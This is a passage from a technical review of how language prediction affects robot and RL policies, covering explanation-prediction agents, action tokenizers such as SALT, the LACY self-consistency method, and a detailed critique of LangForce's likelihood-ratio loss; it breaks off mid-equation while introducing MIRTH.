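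The researchers then made the data ambiguous. During training, the correct object was unique in colour, shape *and* texture, so an agent could earn every reward by using any of the three. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture, while the fourth had nothing unique. Some agents had learned without explanations. Others had predicted explanations that mentioned only one of the features. The table shows how often each feature determined the choice:

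| Feature | Without explanations | When the explanations named this feature |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55.4% | 95.5% |
| Shape | 24.2% | 87.5% |
| Texture | 15.4% | 86.2% |

The rewards were the same in every condition, so the text determined which rule the agents followed. This is strong evidence that a prediction target can change behaviour, rather than only adding readable information to the network. Texture is the most striking case, because agents rarely used it on their own.

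Other experiments by Lampinen and colleagues help to explain the effect, although they used the unambiguous tasks:

- Random explanations that had nothing to do with the objects in the room didn't help. Explanations that fitted the room but ignored what the agent was doing led to slower learning.
- Giving the agents the explanations as input didn't help. When the explanations were both input and target, performance was worse than with targets alone, presumably because the agent could pass the text straight through.
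- Training the agents to reconstruct the image was neither necessary nor sufficient, although an image contains far more information than a sentence.
- In half of the episodes, some agents received a word such as "red" and had to choose the matching object. This did not help them find the odd one out.

The last result is a little surprising, since following those commands also requires an agent to recognise colours and shapes. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that explanations work better because they draw attention to a feature at the moment it matters. They ran each version of the command training only twice, so the reason remains uncertain.

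The result is encouraging, but predicting explanations could fix the vision shortcut only under two conditions. First, somebody has to know which feature the policy should follow, because explanations that named colour made the agents follow colour just as reliably. Second, the text must vary independently of the shortcut. In Lampinen's tasks, colours and textures appeared in new combinations from one episode to the next, so an agent had to look at an object's texture to describe it. In the recordings of the two bags, the camera angle predicts the bag, so a policy could learn to output "reaching for the snack bag" from the angle alone.

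The agents also couldn't switch rules on request. An agent trained with texture explanations prefers unique textures, and it has no input for asking it to choose by shape instead. The explanations fixed this preference during training, whereas an instruction-following robot must change its goal with each command.

### Working out the rule afresh each time

One of Lampinen's experiments did require a changeable rule. Each episode had four rounds, and the same single feature mattered in all of them. In the first three rounds, no object was unique until the agent used a "magic wand" to change the colour, shape or texture of one of them. It could then pick the odd one out and learn from the reward whether it had changed the right feature. The fourth round had no wand and carried ten times the reward. As in the ambiguous experiment, it offered a different unique object for each feature.

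In the harder version of this task, the explanations now identified the feature that mattered in that episode. Agents again had to predict the explanations and were never shown them. Agents trained this way chose correctly in the fourth round 90.5% of the time, compared with 24.6% for agents trained without explanations, which is close to chance.

This is closer to a goal variable than a fixed preference is. The objects in the fourth round don't reveal which feature matters, so the agent has to use information from the earlier rounds, and a different result in those rounds should lead to a different choice. The agent could hold this information in a single internal state or look back through its memory each time it acts. Either way, it works out the rule by experimenting, so the study shows that predicted text can help an agent learn to *infer* a goal, which is different from learning to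 accept one from an instruction.

### Naming the goal isn't always what helps

*State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (Nasir, James and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach. Its agents explore small grid worlds without being told the goal or the rules for combining objects, and they receive a reward only at the end. At every step, the agent predicts a short description of its position and inventory, the goal, the next subgoal, and whether its previous action helped. It never sees this description as input.

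Across 60 tasks, predicting the text helped most at medium difficulty. It improved results on all 15 tasks where the agent had to make an object and then reach or hold it, and on about 40% of the harder tasks, where the agent had to place objects side by side. It made little difference on the easiest tasks, and no agent solved the hardest.

Nasir and colleagues got less intuitive results when they removed parts of the description. On one medium task, a policy trained to predict only the goal and subgoal had an average return of about 0.1, far below the full method. Predicting only position and the result of the last action worked well, even though this text never named the goal.

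They also measured how easily a small model could extract the current subgoal from the agent's internal state. This was easy when the agent was trained to predict the full description. When the goal text was left out of that description, it was harder than in an agent that predicted no text. So an agent can apparently perform well without a readable subgoal, and training it to name the subgoal doesn't ensure good performance. The detailed comparisons cover only a couple of tasks, but they are a reason not to assume that a readable goal produced the improvement.

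### The same question in robot policies

Recent robot policies use a related method. They receive a command and learn to predict further text that the command doesn't contain, such as the next subtask. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, trained VLAs on text that described a plan, the current subtask, the positions of objects and the next movement. They varied how the text entered training and whether the robot generated it while acting. The simulated tests used 90 LIBERO tasks, including versions with moved and added objects:

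| Training | Text generated while acting | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | no | 67.4% | 50.5% |
| Separate text and action examples, mixed together | no | 69.3% | |
| Text first, then actions | no | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Text before each action, sometimes left out | no | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Text before each action | yes | 76.6% | 77.5% |

The mixed version, which is the closest to a simple auxiliary loss, improved success by only about two points. Learning the text first, or placing it directly before the action, worked better. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues suspect that the network in the mixed version learned the two tasks with largely separate parameters, so it made little use of what it learned from the text when predicting actions. They haven't tested this explanation inside the network, but it fits the results.

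In simulation, a policy trained to generate text before each action did equally well when it no longer generated the text. On the real robot, generating the text helped, mainly because the robot was less likely to pick up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. In one real-robot test, the robot had to reach for ketchup, a wrench or a mallet, all unfamiliar objects. The ordinary policy succeeded 11% of the time, the one that learned text first never succeeded, and the one that generated text while acting succeeded 67% of the time. There were few trials, but a higher average success rate clearly need not mean that a policy is better at choosing the named object.

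*π0.5* (2025) reports a comparable experiment with household robots. The full model turns a command such as "clean the bedroom" into a subtask such as "pick up pillow", then uses it to choose actions. A version that learned to predict subtasks but did not predict them when acting came second among the alternatives. Removing the subtask examples from training made the results significantly worse, so much of the benefit came from learning to predict the text. *SuperSuit*, a 2026 system for collecting robot demonstrations, includes a variant of π0.5 with an added language head that predicts the current subtask.

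*SeeQ* (2026) gives a small example of the limits such a head may have. It trains two versions of a value function, a network that estimates how well a task is going. Both learn to predict the current subtask, but only one uses that prediction directly in its estimate. On a recording of a robot hanging up a shirt, the two estimates looked similar overall. With the direct connection, the estimate dropped most sharply in the same frame that the subtask changed, at all five transitions. The other version could also name the current subtask, but its estimate behaved differently around those changes.

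## What do manipulation models gain when the instruction must be recoverable from their actions?

A robot policy can learn to name its current subtask without its movements reflecting that subtask, because the language head takes the network's internal state as input. Other methods for robot arms predict the instruction from the movement itself, or a compressed version of it, so storing a copy of the instruction inside the network doesn't improve the prediction.

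### Early models that translated both ways

The idea is older than VLAs. *Bidirectional Translation between Robot Actions and Linguistic Descriptions by Aligned Representations* (Yamada, Matsunaga and Ogata, 2018) trained two autoencoders, networks that compress their input into a short code and reconstruct it. One handled robot movements and the other sentences. Training also pulled the code for each movement towards the code for its description, so the system could encode a sentence and decode it as a movement, or the reverse.

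Özdemir, Kerzel and colleagues (2022), in *Language Model-Based Paired Variational Autoencoders for Robotic Language Learning*, build on this model and give the loss that ties the codes together:

L_bind = Σ_i d(u_i, m_i) + Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} max(0, Δ + d(u_i, m_i) − d(u_j, m_i))

Here u_i is the code for sentence i, m_i is the code for the matching movement, and d is the distance between two codes. The first term pulls each pair together. The second term is zero only when a movement's own sentence is closer to it than every other sentence by at least the margin Δ. A low loss therefore means that picking the sentence nearest to a movement recovers the right one.

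Their simulated humanoid sat in front of two coloured cubes and could push, pull or slide either one, slowly or fast. Every arrangement of cubes was paired with all twelve actions, so the task couldn't be inferred from the scene alone. Each movement had eight equivalent descriptions. Yamada's model, which was designed for one description per movement, correctly described 34% of new combinations. Adding random variation to the codes raised this to 65%, and processing the image's red, green and blue channels separately raised it to 90%.

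In the other direction, the movement decoder receives only the sentence's code, the camera features and the arm's own position. The code should work as a goal variable, since no other input specifies which cube to move. Özdemir and colleagues found the generated joint angles were close to the recorded ones, but they never ran the movements in the simulator, so there is no success rate.

Collecting movements paired with sentences takes a lot of work. *Learning Bidirectional Translation between Descriptions and Actions with Small Paired Data* (Toyoda, Suzuki and colleagues, 2022) first trained the two autoencoders on unpaired data, then linked them using a small paired set. VLAs instead get much of their language ability from pretraining, so the movements are the part not yet linked to language.

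### How movements become tokens

In VLAs that output movements as tokens, an action tokenizer translates between the tokens and the arm's motion. In BridgeV2, a large set of recordings of people steering a real arm, each time step has seven numbers: three for the gripper's change in position, three for its rotation and one for whether it is open. A chunk of eight steps has 56 numbers, which a tokenizer might compress into seven tokens.

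The simplest tokenizers divide the range of each number into bins. FAST, a widely used alternative, describes a movement by its frequencies, much as audio compression does, and then merges common patterns into single tokens. A VQ-VAE learns its vocabulary, called a codebook. Its encoder turns a chunk of motion into a vector and replaces that vector with the nearest codebook entries, and its decoder turns those entries back into motion. In the version used here, the first entry is a rough approximation and each later entry corrects some of the remaining error.

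All three kinds usually aim for accurate reconstruction. Li and colleagues, who introduced the tokenizer SALT in *Lost in Reconstruction*, suspected that this aim loses distinctions that matter in language. A small rotation can separate "flip" from "move", while two very different paths can both count as "put".

One test of this used 27,271 BridgeV2 recordings whose instructions use 17 verbs. Without any information about the recording, the uncertainty about the verb is about 2.72 bits. A classifier given the arm's motion recovered 1.26 of these bits, one given the first and last camera images recovered 1.48, and one given both recovered 1.54. The motion contains information about the verb, but it adds only 0.06 bits to what the images provide. About two thirds of that gain came from "move" and "put", which people often use for much the same thing.

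Tokenizing the motion loses some of the information about the verb. Li and colleagues trained classifiers to name the verb and scored them with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives rare verbs the same weight as common ones. The score was 53.0 for the original motion, 43.1 for tokens made with 256 bins per number, and below 40 for the more compressed FAST and VQ-VAE tokens. For all three types of token, stronger compression generally lost more information.

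### Training the tokenizer to preserve the instruction

SALT is a VQ-VAE with one more term in its loss:

L = L_recon + L_VQ + λ L_align

L_recon measures how accurately the decoder reproduces the motion, and L_VQ keeps the encoder's output close to the codebook entries. The new term works as follows:

1. The tokenizer divides a complete recording into chunks and turns each chunk into a vector, the sum of its codebook entries.
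2. A pretrained vision-language model receives these vectors in order, as if they were words, along with a short prompt asking for a description.
3. The model predicts the recording's instruction word by word.

If P is the sequence of vectors, s is the prompt and w_1, …, w_N are the words of the instruction, then

L_align = −(1/N) Σ_t log p(w_t | w_1, …, w_{t−1}, P, s)

The vision-language model stays frozen, which limits how far it and the tokenizer can develop a private code. The gradient passes through it and updates the tokenizer's encoder and codebook. After this stage, Li and colleagues discard the vision-language model, freeze the tokenizer and train a VLA in the usual way to predict the tokens.

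The predictor receives no image, so it can't guess the instruction from the scene. It is also unlikely to tell from the motion alone whether the arm picked up a carrot or a spoon. The motion presumably helps it predict mainly the words that describe the movement, although the loss doesn't single out verbs.

Li and colleagues trained a small VLA with half a billion parameters on BridgeV2 with each of three tokenizers. They compressed the motion by similar amounts, and the VQ-VAE differed from SALT only in lacking L_align. Each policy then made 24 attempts at each of four tasks in SimplerEnv, or 96 in total:

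| Tokenizer | Success | Verb score from tokens | Verb score from the policy's token embeddings | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAST | 31.2% | 30.3 | 36.3 | 0.113 |
| VQ-VAE | 42.7% | 37.3 | 38.3 | 0.080 |
| SALT | 71.9% | 39.1 | 43.7 | 0.088 |

SALT did best on all four tasks. Its largest improvements over the VQ-VAE were in stacking blocks, from 33% to 71%, and in putting an eggplant in a basket, from 33% to 79%.

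Some of SALT's codes became specific to one verb. In the training data, 98% of one code's uses came from instructions about flipping something. For another code, 74% of uses came from "turn" instructions, and most of the rest came from the instruction "lever vertical to front", which describes the same movement without the verb. The VQ-VAE gave most of these action chunks a code that it also used for many other actions. Its most specific codes were for common verbs such as "put" and "sweep".

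### Does the language explain the improvement?

The 29-point advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain. A gap that large over 96 attempts is too large to be chance variation between attempts. However, Li and colleagues seem to have trained only one policy per tokenizer. Results in this simulator also vary a lot, which is why *ActionCodec* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran 120 attempts per task instead of the usual 24.

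It's harder to say why SALT helped. The verb score from its tokens rose by less than two points, from 37.3 to 39.1, while success rose by 29 points. Ordinary accuracy rose more, from 54.5% to 58.7%, which is about the same as for the original motion, but "move" and "put" make up 65% of the recordings and dominate that figure. The test tasks also use only "put" and "stack", so special codes for flipping and turning can't have contributed much directly. Li and colleagues say they haven't established that the more meaningful codes caused the policy to improve.

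Another explanation is that SALT's tokens are simply easier to learn. Dong and colleagues studied what happens when a tokenizer's window moves forward by one time step. The movement hardly changes, but with an ordinary VQ tokenizer about three quarters of the tokens did. They trained other tokenizers to give similar codes to a movement and a slightly noisy copy of it, a change that involves no language at all. The results on LIBERO-Goal after 500 training steps were:

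| Tokens that stay the same | Success |
|---|---|
| 26% | 8.2% |
| 40% | 12.4% |
| 70% | 33.4% |

Dong and colleagues used language to train ActionCodec, the tokenizer they built from these findings. One of its losses makes the code for a movement match an embedding of its own instruction better than the embeddings of other instructions. They found that this loss also made the tokens more stable. SALT might make tokens more stable too, since all the chunks in a recording have to help predict the same sentence. Li and colleagues don't report how stable their tokens are, so it would be useful to measure this. A better test would be to compare SALT with a tokenizer that is equally stable but learned without language.

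Some evidence suggests that language in the tokenizer changes what a policy attends to. With the instruction-matching loss, the policy's attention maps focused on the objects mentioned in the instruction. With a loss that only matched neighbouring moments in time, they focused on habits in the demonstrations, such as particular grasp points. This evidence consists of a few attention maps, and Dong and colleagues don't report how much the language loss alone contributed to success.

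SALT changes the codes that the policy uses to represent movements, but its loss doesn't act on how the policy processes the instruction. A code can't carry more information than the movement it comes from, so SALT can at best preserve what the demonstrator's movement revealed about the instruction beyond what the scene already did. If each scene has only one task, the movement reveals nothing more, however specific the codes are to their verbs. The policy can then predict a meaningful "flip" code from the image and ignore the word "flip". The SimplerEnv test wouldn't expose this, because it doesn't swap the instruction within a scene.

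### Other ways to align actions with language

*X-Tokenizer* (Kang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on a real robot. Its tokenizer is trained with three additional losses. The first trains the codes to match features from a frozen vision-language model that encodes the images and the instruction together. The second trains the tokenizer to predict that model's features for the next camera frame. The third trains it to predict hidden codes from the remaining ones.

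On seven tabletop tasks, with ten attempts at each, the robot completed an average of 77.4% of the task stages, compared with 69.1% using the same kind of tokenizer without the three losses and 73.0% using FAST. The policy also became better at pointing to named things in images, scoring 85.9% compared with 79.4% without the losses. But Kang and colleagues removed all three losses together, and even the matching loss mixes vision with language, so the experiment can't show how much the language contributed.

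The better codes are less precise. Their reconstruction error roughly doubled, from 0.0082 to 0.0169, almost entirely because of the two losses based on vision-language features. This matters less because the robot doesn't use the codes when it acts. They serve as extra training targets for the vision-language part of the policy, while a separate network produces continuous motion. The improvement must therefore have come from better internal features. A SALT policy, by contrast, has to output the codes themselves.

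Aligning a policy's features with actions can help even when the policy isn't trained to recover the instruction. *PAIR* (Feng, Sun and Li, 2026) trains a policy's vision-language features to match a compressed version of the demonstrator's actions. On a real robot, this raised success from 51.4% to 65.0% over seven tasks. On LIBERO-Plus, which changes LIBERO's cameras, lighting, wording and other conditions, success rose from 59.1% to 64.2%. The gain was 8.1 points with altered camera views but only half a point with altered instructions, so a large overall improvement from alignment doesn't imply that the policy has become better at using language.

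*Language-Forcing* (2026) trains a humanoid robot's predicted features of future video to match descriptions generated by a frozen vision-language model. The video branch can read the planned actions, but the action branch can't read the video features, and the language branch is removed before the robot acts. Any benefit to the actions must therefore come from training the branches together.

### Acting, describing and checking

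All these losses use recorded movements and never score what the policy itself would do. *LACY* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) scores the policy's own actions in simple pick-and-place tasks. An action is two points in an overhead image, one where the gripper should pick something up and one where it should put it down.

A single fine-tuned vision-language model does three jobs. It turns an image and an instruction into an action, describes an action given the image, and judges whether two descriptions of a task agree. When describing an action, the model receives the action's two points but not the original instruction, so it can't copy the instruction. Before each job, it lists the objects in the image and their positions.

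The model then generates more training data:

1. It takes an instruction and image from the training set, chooses an action, describes that action and compares the description with the instruction.
2. If they clearly agree, it moves on, since it has little to learn from that example.
3. Otherwise it samples several alternative actions and writes several descriptions of each.
4. It keeps an action if at least half of its descriptions agree with the instruction.

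The agreement score is

c = 1 / (1 + e^−(z₁ − z₀))

where z₁ and z₀ are the model's raw scores for answering "1" (consistent) and "0" (inconsistent). If they are 2 and 0, for example, c is 0.88. Finally, Hong and colleagues retrain the original model on the demonstrations and the accepted actions together. This is the reverse of the filter in RSI-Nav, which keeps descriptions that the navigator can follow.

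They tested several versions in 100 new simulated scenes, after training on 1,000 demonstrations:

| Version | Correct actions | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each job | 78% | 78% |
| One model for all jobs | 83% | 80% |
| One model, with self-generated data | 93% | 85% |
| One model, without listing the objects first | 52% | 43% |

Learning to describe actions in the same network improved action choice by five scenes out of 100, which could easily be chance. Self-generated data added another ten, which is better evidence. Finding the objects first made the largest difference. Without that step, the single model's score fell from 83% to 52%. GPT-4o had the same bottleneck, choosing correct actions 90% of the time when it received the true object positions and 28% when it didn't.

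When Hong and colleagues started from only 100 demonstrations, models trained on a mixture of real and self-generated examples initially did worse at acting and describing than models trained on real examples alone. The models trained on the mixture then improved over three rounds of self-training.

On a real arm, the single model completed 60% of pick-and-place attempts, compared with 55% for separate models. Both approaches used the same 212 real demonstrations for training. Neither used self-generated data, so the comparison measures only the benefit of joint training. The five-point difference could be the result of just a few attempts.

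A weakness of the consistency check is that the same model acts, describes and judges. If it mistakes a mustard bottle for a bottle of soap, it may reach for the mustard when asked for soap and then describe the action as picking up the soap. The description matches the instruction, so the mistake enters the training data. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their check isn't trained to catch errors in locating objects, and that such errors can spread. The check also considers only the two planned points, so it can't test whether the gripper would hold the object.

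It's not clear that the ten-point gain comes from the check. The method selects the cases where the model is least sure, and each accepted example pairs an existing image and its instruction with a new action. Some of the improvement might therefore come from practising difficult cases more often. A comparison that repeated the original demonstrations for those cases would help separate the two effects. The cycle also never pairs an old image with a new instruction, so the scene remains just as informative about the task.

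## Does rewarding information about the instruction stop robots from guessing the task from the scene?

A tokenizer like SALT can preserve only what a movement reveals about the instruction, which is nothing if each scene comes with only one task. Lian and colleagues designed LangForce to address this by rewarding a policy for what its actions reveal about the instruction beyond what the scene already reveals. Policies trained with LangForce succeed more often. But in the published loss, the term that should measure this information doesn't take actions as input, so the improvement probably has other causes.

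### The likelihood ratio

Lian and colleagues start from Bayes' rule, as Kurita and Cho did for navigation:

π(a | s, l) = p(l | a, s) p(a | s) / p(l | s)

Here s is the scene, a is the action and l is the instruction. p(a | s) describes what a robot usually does in this scene, and p(l | a, s) is how likely the instruction is, given the scene and the action. If the scene already reveals the task, knowing the action doesn't make the instruction easier to predict. Then p(l | a, s) is about equal to p(l | s), the two cancel, and the policy reduces to p(a | s), which is the vision shortcut.

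Dividing both sides by p(a | s) and taking logarithms gives the quantity that LangForce is supposed to maximise:

log [ π(a | s, l) / p(a | s) ] = log p(l | a, s) − log p(l | s)

This is the pointwise mutual information, and its average is the conditional mutual information. In the example where a cup and a bowl are on the table and each is requested half the time, the average is 1 bit for an arm that follows the instruction and zero for one that always fetches the cup.

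The scene limits how large the ratio can be, as it limits any measure of this information, and the limit is zero when the scene alone determines the task. Even a perfect implementation could therefore help only in scenes that leave some doubt about the task. Lian and colleagues derive a version of this limit but present the ratio as the way around it.

### One network, two orders of tokens

LangForce is built on *StarVLA* (2026), an open-source codebase for combining different vision-language models and action heads. LangForce uses it to connect Qwen3-VL, a four-billion-parameter vision-language model, to an action head that generates continuous motion.

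Lian and colleagues add 64 new tokens, called latent action queries, to the vision-language model's vocabulary. Each starts as a learned vector and gathers information from other tokens as it passes through the network. The action head receives the final states of these 64 tokens and nothing else from the vision-language model, so the instruction can influence the movement only through them.

The model reads tokens in order, and each token can use only the ones before it. Moving the queries therefore changes what they have access to. LangForce runs every training example through the same network twice:

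| Branch | Order of tokens | What the queries can read |
|---|---|---|
| Scene-only | images, queries, instruction | images |
| Full | images, instruction, queries | images and instruction |

In both branches, the action head learns to reproduce the demonstrator's movement by flow matching. Training mixes the recorded movement a₁ with random noise a₀ to get a_t = t a₁ + (1 − t) a₀, and the head learns to predict the direction from noise to movement:

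L_FM(H) = E ‖ v(a_t, t, H) − (a₁ − a₀) ‖²

Here v is the head's prediction and H is the set of query states the head receives. In the scene-only branch, Lian and colleagues stop the gradient of this loss at the action head to avoid teaching the vision-language model to choose actions from images alone.

The ratio term compares how well the two branches predict the words of the instruction:

R = log p(l | s, H_scene) − sg( log p(l | s) )

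The first part comes from the scene-only branch, where the instruction follows the images and the queries. The second comes from the full branch, where it directly follows the images. The stop-gradient, sg, treats the second part as a constant. Without it, the network could raise R by becoming worse at predicting instructions from images. The complete loss is

L = (1 − λ) L_FM(H_full) + λ L_FM(H_scene) − β R

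with λ = 0.3 and β = 0.1. The robot uses only the full branch when it acts, so the scene-only branch adds no cost at that stage.

### How much success improved

The baseline in these comparisons is the same vision-language model with the same kind of action head, trained in the ordinary way.

| Test | Baseline | LangForce |
|---|---|---|
| SimplerEnv, four tasks | 55.2% | 66.5% |
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 47.8% | 52.6% |
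| LIBERO-Goal | 97.4% | 99.4% |
| Real robot, one block of a familiar colour | 21 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Real robot, one red block (new colour) | 2 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Real robot, four vegetables | 71 of 120 | 97 of 120 |

The vegetable test is the most convincing. Lian and colleagues recorded 100 demonstrations for each of an eggplant, a pepper, a carrot and a cucumber in the same scene, so the instruction mattered during training. LangForce did better with all four, and a difference of 26 successes in 120 trials is too large to be chance variation between attempts. However, the results don't distinguish reaching for the wrong vegetable from dropping the right one.

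In the block test, the robot learned from demonstrations that each moved one green, blue or yellow block, with several colours on the table. It then had to put one or more blocks into a box, with cabinets and wrenches added as distractions. With three blocks, LangForce succeeded in 14 of 30 trials and the baseline in 9. π0.5 did about as well as LangForce on familiar colours, succeeding in 25 of 30 trials with one block and 13 of 30 with three. It moved the red block, which no demonstration had moved, in 7 of 30 trials.

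LIBERO-Goal leaves little room for improvement because an ordinary policy already has to use the instruction. The gain is ten more successes in 500 attempts.

The SimplerEnv gain is the largest in simulation but also the least certain, because the baseline score may be too low. StarVLA's *Evaluation SimplerEnv* reports 65.3% for the same model and action head, which would leave LangForce ahead by 1.2 points. Much of the difference between the two baseline scores comes from one task, putting an eggplant in a basket, where StarVLA reports 100% and Lian and colleagues report 54.2%.

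The baseline's four task scores also exactly match 21, 12, 7 and 13 successes out of 24, so they probably come from 24 attempts per task. LangForce's scores don't fit a total of 24, and Lian and colleagues describe running 480 trials for their own evaluation.

The training data might differ too. The paper describes training on two collections of recordings, Bridge and Fractal, for 50,000 steps. The training script that Lian and colleagues published with their model uses only Bridge and runs for up to 100,000 steps. The script may be just an example, but the choice of data matters a lot. StarVLA's *Model Zoo* lists an older model that scores 63.6% after training on both collections and 71.4% after training on Bridge alone.

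The RoboCasa baseline is on firmer ground, since StarVLA's *RoboCasa Evaluation* gives the same 47.8%. Here the breakdown by task is informative. If LangForce works by making the policy use language, it should help most where a policy without language does badly. The table compares it with the baseline and with the images-only model from the pilot experiments:

| Tasks | Images only | Baseline | LangForce |
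|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a cabinet, drawer or microwave | 54.0% | 50.3% | 55.7% |
| Moving an object from a tray | 44.8% | 39.2% | 47.2% |
| Moving an object from a cutting board | 45.2% | 52.8% | 53.2% |
| Moving an object from a placemat | 32.5% | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| Moving an object from a plate | 42.0% | 58.5% | 58.5% |

Overall, LangForce's gains look more like better perception or control than better attention to the instruction. Instructions help most on the plate tasks, by 16.5 points, but LangForce adds nothing there. The single task where the baseline most outscored the images-only model was moving an object from a cutting board to a tiered basket, and LangForce scored 44% on it against the baseline's 56%, a difference of six attempts. Nearly two thirds of the total gain comes from the tray and closing tasks, where the images-only model had already beaten the baseline. The placemat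 tasks do fit the idea that LangForce improves the use of language, and Lian and colleagues use one of them as their example.

### Which parts produced the gain

LangForce changes several things at once, and Lian and colleagues tested most of them separately on SimplerEnv:

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.2% |
| Baseline, also predicting the instruction from the scene | 56.9% |
| Queries only | 57.5% |
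| Queries and two branches, without the ratio term (β = 0) | 61.3% |
| Queries and ratio term, without the scene-only action loss (λ = 0) | 63.3% |
| Complete method | 66.5% |

(One passage in the paper gives the complete method 63.5%, but all the tables give 66.5%.)

The queries account for 2.3 points of the 11.3-point gain. The other nine points come from the scene-only action loss and the ratio term, and the split depends on which is added first. If the action loss comes first, it adds 3.8 points and the ratio term then adds 5.2. If the ratio term comes first, it adds 5.8 and the action loss then adds 3.2. Either way, the ratio term seems to contribute about half of the total gain.

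These differences aren't much larger than the other fluctuations in the results. Adding the queries lowered success at putting a spoon on a towel from 87.5% to 74.6% and raised success with the eggplant by about as much. With 16 queries instead of 64, the average was 49.7%, well below the baseline. Raising the weight β from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered the complete method's success rate to 61.6%, about the same as without the ratio term. The reported settings are also the best of those tried on these same four tasks, which tends to inflate the complete method's results.

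Lian and colleagues think the scene-only action loss helps because a separate visual pathway learns the habitual movements in the data, so the full branch can specialize in language. But both branches use the same action head, and nothing subtracts one branch's output from the other's. The scene-only loss trains that shared head to produce the demonstrated movement without the instruction, so it might work like ordinary data augmentation by giving the head extra training on incomplete information.

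### The ratio term never sees an action

The derivation requires p(l | a, s), the probability of the instruction given the scene *and the action*. The loss instead uses p(l | s, H_scene), where H_scene is the set of query states in the scene-only branch. These queries start from the same learned vectors every time, and their only input is the images. They come before the instruction, so it can't affect them, and they don't receive the demonstrator's action. Their final states therefore depend only on the scene.

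A function of the scene can't add information to the scene. Whatever the network's weights,

I(L; H_scene | S) = 0

On the table with the cup and the bowl, the query states are identical whichever object somebody asks for. The best possible prediction is still 50% for each, and the ratio is zero. Replacing the demonstrator's reach for the bowl with a reach for the cup would not change R, because R doesn't depend on the recorded action.

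Lian and colleagues justify the substitution by saying that the queries encode action information "via the prior" and so stand in for an action chosen from the scene alone. Even if the queries did stand in for that action, it would be the same for every instruction, so it would give no further information about which one the robot received. The training set-up also weakens the claim that the queries encode action information, because the gradient of the scene-only action loss stops at the action head and can't update them. The queries can learn about actions only indirectly, through the weights they share with the full branch.

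The stop-gradient has another consequence. It makes the subtracted part a constant, so the gradient of R is simply

∇R = ∇ log p(l | s, H_scene)

This trains the network to predict the instruction from the scene, with 64 extra tokens in between. Those tokens can make the prediction easier by giving the network more computation to process the images, so R can be positive in practice. But that gain comes from the extra computation, not from the robot's actions.

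Lian and colleagues tested plain prediction of the instruction from the scene as a control, and warn that it can strengthen the vision shortcut. The control scored 56.9%, far below LangForce, but it also lacked LangForce's queries and second branch. A fairer comparison would keep both and replace only R with plain prediction.

Yu and Ye's StarVLA implementation, *LangForce.py*, follows the same design. It places the queries before the instruction in the scene-only branch, blocks the gradient through the subtracted part, and uses the recorded actions only in the two action losses. The published training script selects this version, which is labelled "LangForceV5".

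The file also has two features that the paper doesn't mention. One restricts the ratio to the 16 words or word pieces that are hardest to predict from the images. The other is a gate that multiplies the ratio by a weight g for each example:

g = 1 / (1 + e^((n − 0.7 m) / 0.5))

Here n is the average loss per token when the network predicts this instruction directly after the images, and m is a running average of n over earlier examples. Suppose m is 2 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). An instruction with a loss of 0.5 then gets a weight of 0.86, while one with a loss of 2 gets 0.23. So the gate gives nearly four times as much weight to the instruction that is easier to guess from the scene, even though a true information term could gain the least from such examples.

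Moving the queries after the instruction wouldn't fix the ratio term, because the queries could then copy the instruction. The predictor needs to receive the action itself. Scoring the policy's own choices would require an action that the policy generated, and a reward or gradient passed back through the action head.

### What the term may do instead

If the ratio term does help, it most likely does so by making the queries better summaries of the image. The queries have to encode the eggplant and the basket for the model to predict "put the eggplant in the basket" from a picture. The full branch uses the same query vectors and the same network, so the action head may receive clearer information about the relevant objects. Learning to describe routes seems to have helped navigators in a similar way. Better summaries would also explain why most of the RoboCasa gain comes from task groups where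 the images-only model had already beaten the baseline.

The term may also preserve the network's language ability. After fine-tuning on robot data, the baseline produced gibberish even when asked plain text questions. LangForce could still solve a mathematics problem and explain the acronym VLA as Very Large Array, although it placed that radio telescope in Spain instead of New Mexico. The model trained on plain instruction prediction remained fluent but confused ordinary questions with robot commands, answering one with "VLA is a blue cloth".

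Lian and colleagues conclude that LangForce preserves language ability by tying words to actions. Their examples are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that any loss for predicting sentences gives a network some training in producing language. In LangForce, this training always comes after the 64 query tokens. Ordinary conversations don't contain those tokens, so the tendency to produce robot commands may not carry over to them. Both explanations rest on a handful of examples.

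### What the entropy figures measure

As further evidence, Lian and colleagues tried to measure H(L | S), the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the scene. On 40,000 LIBERO-Goal samples, the average loss for predicting the correct instruction was 8.51 nats per token for the baseline and 9.47 for LangForce. They interpret the baseline's lower loss as overconfidence about the task and LangForce's higher loss as a sign that it retained a healthy uncertainty.

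These numbers are much too large for that. If ten tasks are equally likely, guessing among them gives a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, for the *whole* instruction. For the six words of "put the bowl on the stove", that is about 0.4 nats per word. A loss of 8.51 is equivalent to guessing uniformly among about 5,000 tokens at every position. Guessing uniformly from the model's entire vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens would give 11.9.

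The loss of a model q combines two quantities:

E[−log q(l | s)] = H(L | S) + D_KL(p ‖ q)

H(L | S) depends only on the dataset, so it is the same for both models. The difference of 0.96 nats therefore comes entirely from the Kullback-Leibler divergence D_KL, which is the model's prediction error and is larger for LangForce. Overconfidence would also raise the loss rather than lower it, because a model that was sure of one task in a scene with ten would be wrong nine times out of ten.

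Both models probably do badly on this test because neither was trained to predict the instruction directly after the images, which the test seems to require. The baseline has no language loss, and LangForce learns to predict the instruction after the queries.

The gate in the code may have almost switched off the ratio term, because an example with the average loss of 9.47 nats would get a weight of only about 0.003. But losses may have been lower earlier in training, and the reported runs may have used other settings. Logging the gate's value during training would show how much weight the term received.

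### Contrasting plans and actions

Sun, Song and colleagues ask the network to match its internal plan to its actions instead of predicting words. In *MIRTH* (2026), a VLA processes the images, then the instruction, then a few learned "reasoning tokens", then the tokens that produce the movement. Its training loss includes the term

L_ra = −(1/B) Σ_i log [ exp(sim(r_i, a_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp(sim(r_i, a_j)/τ) ]

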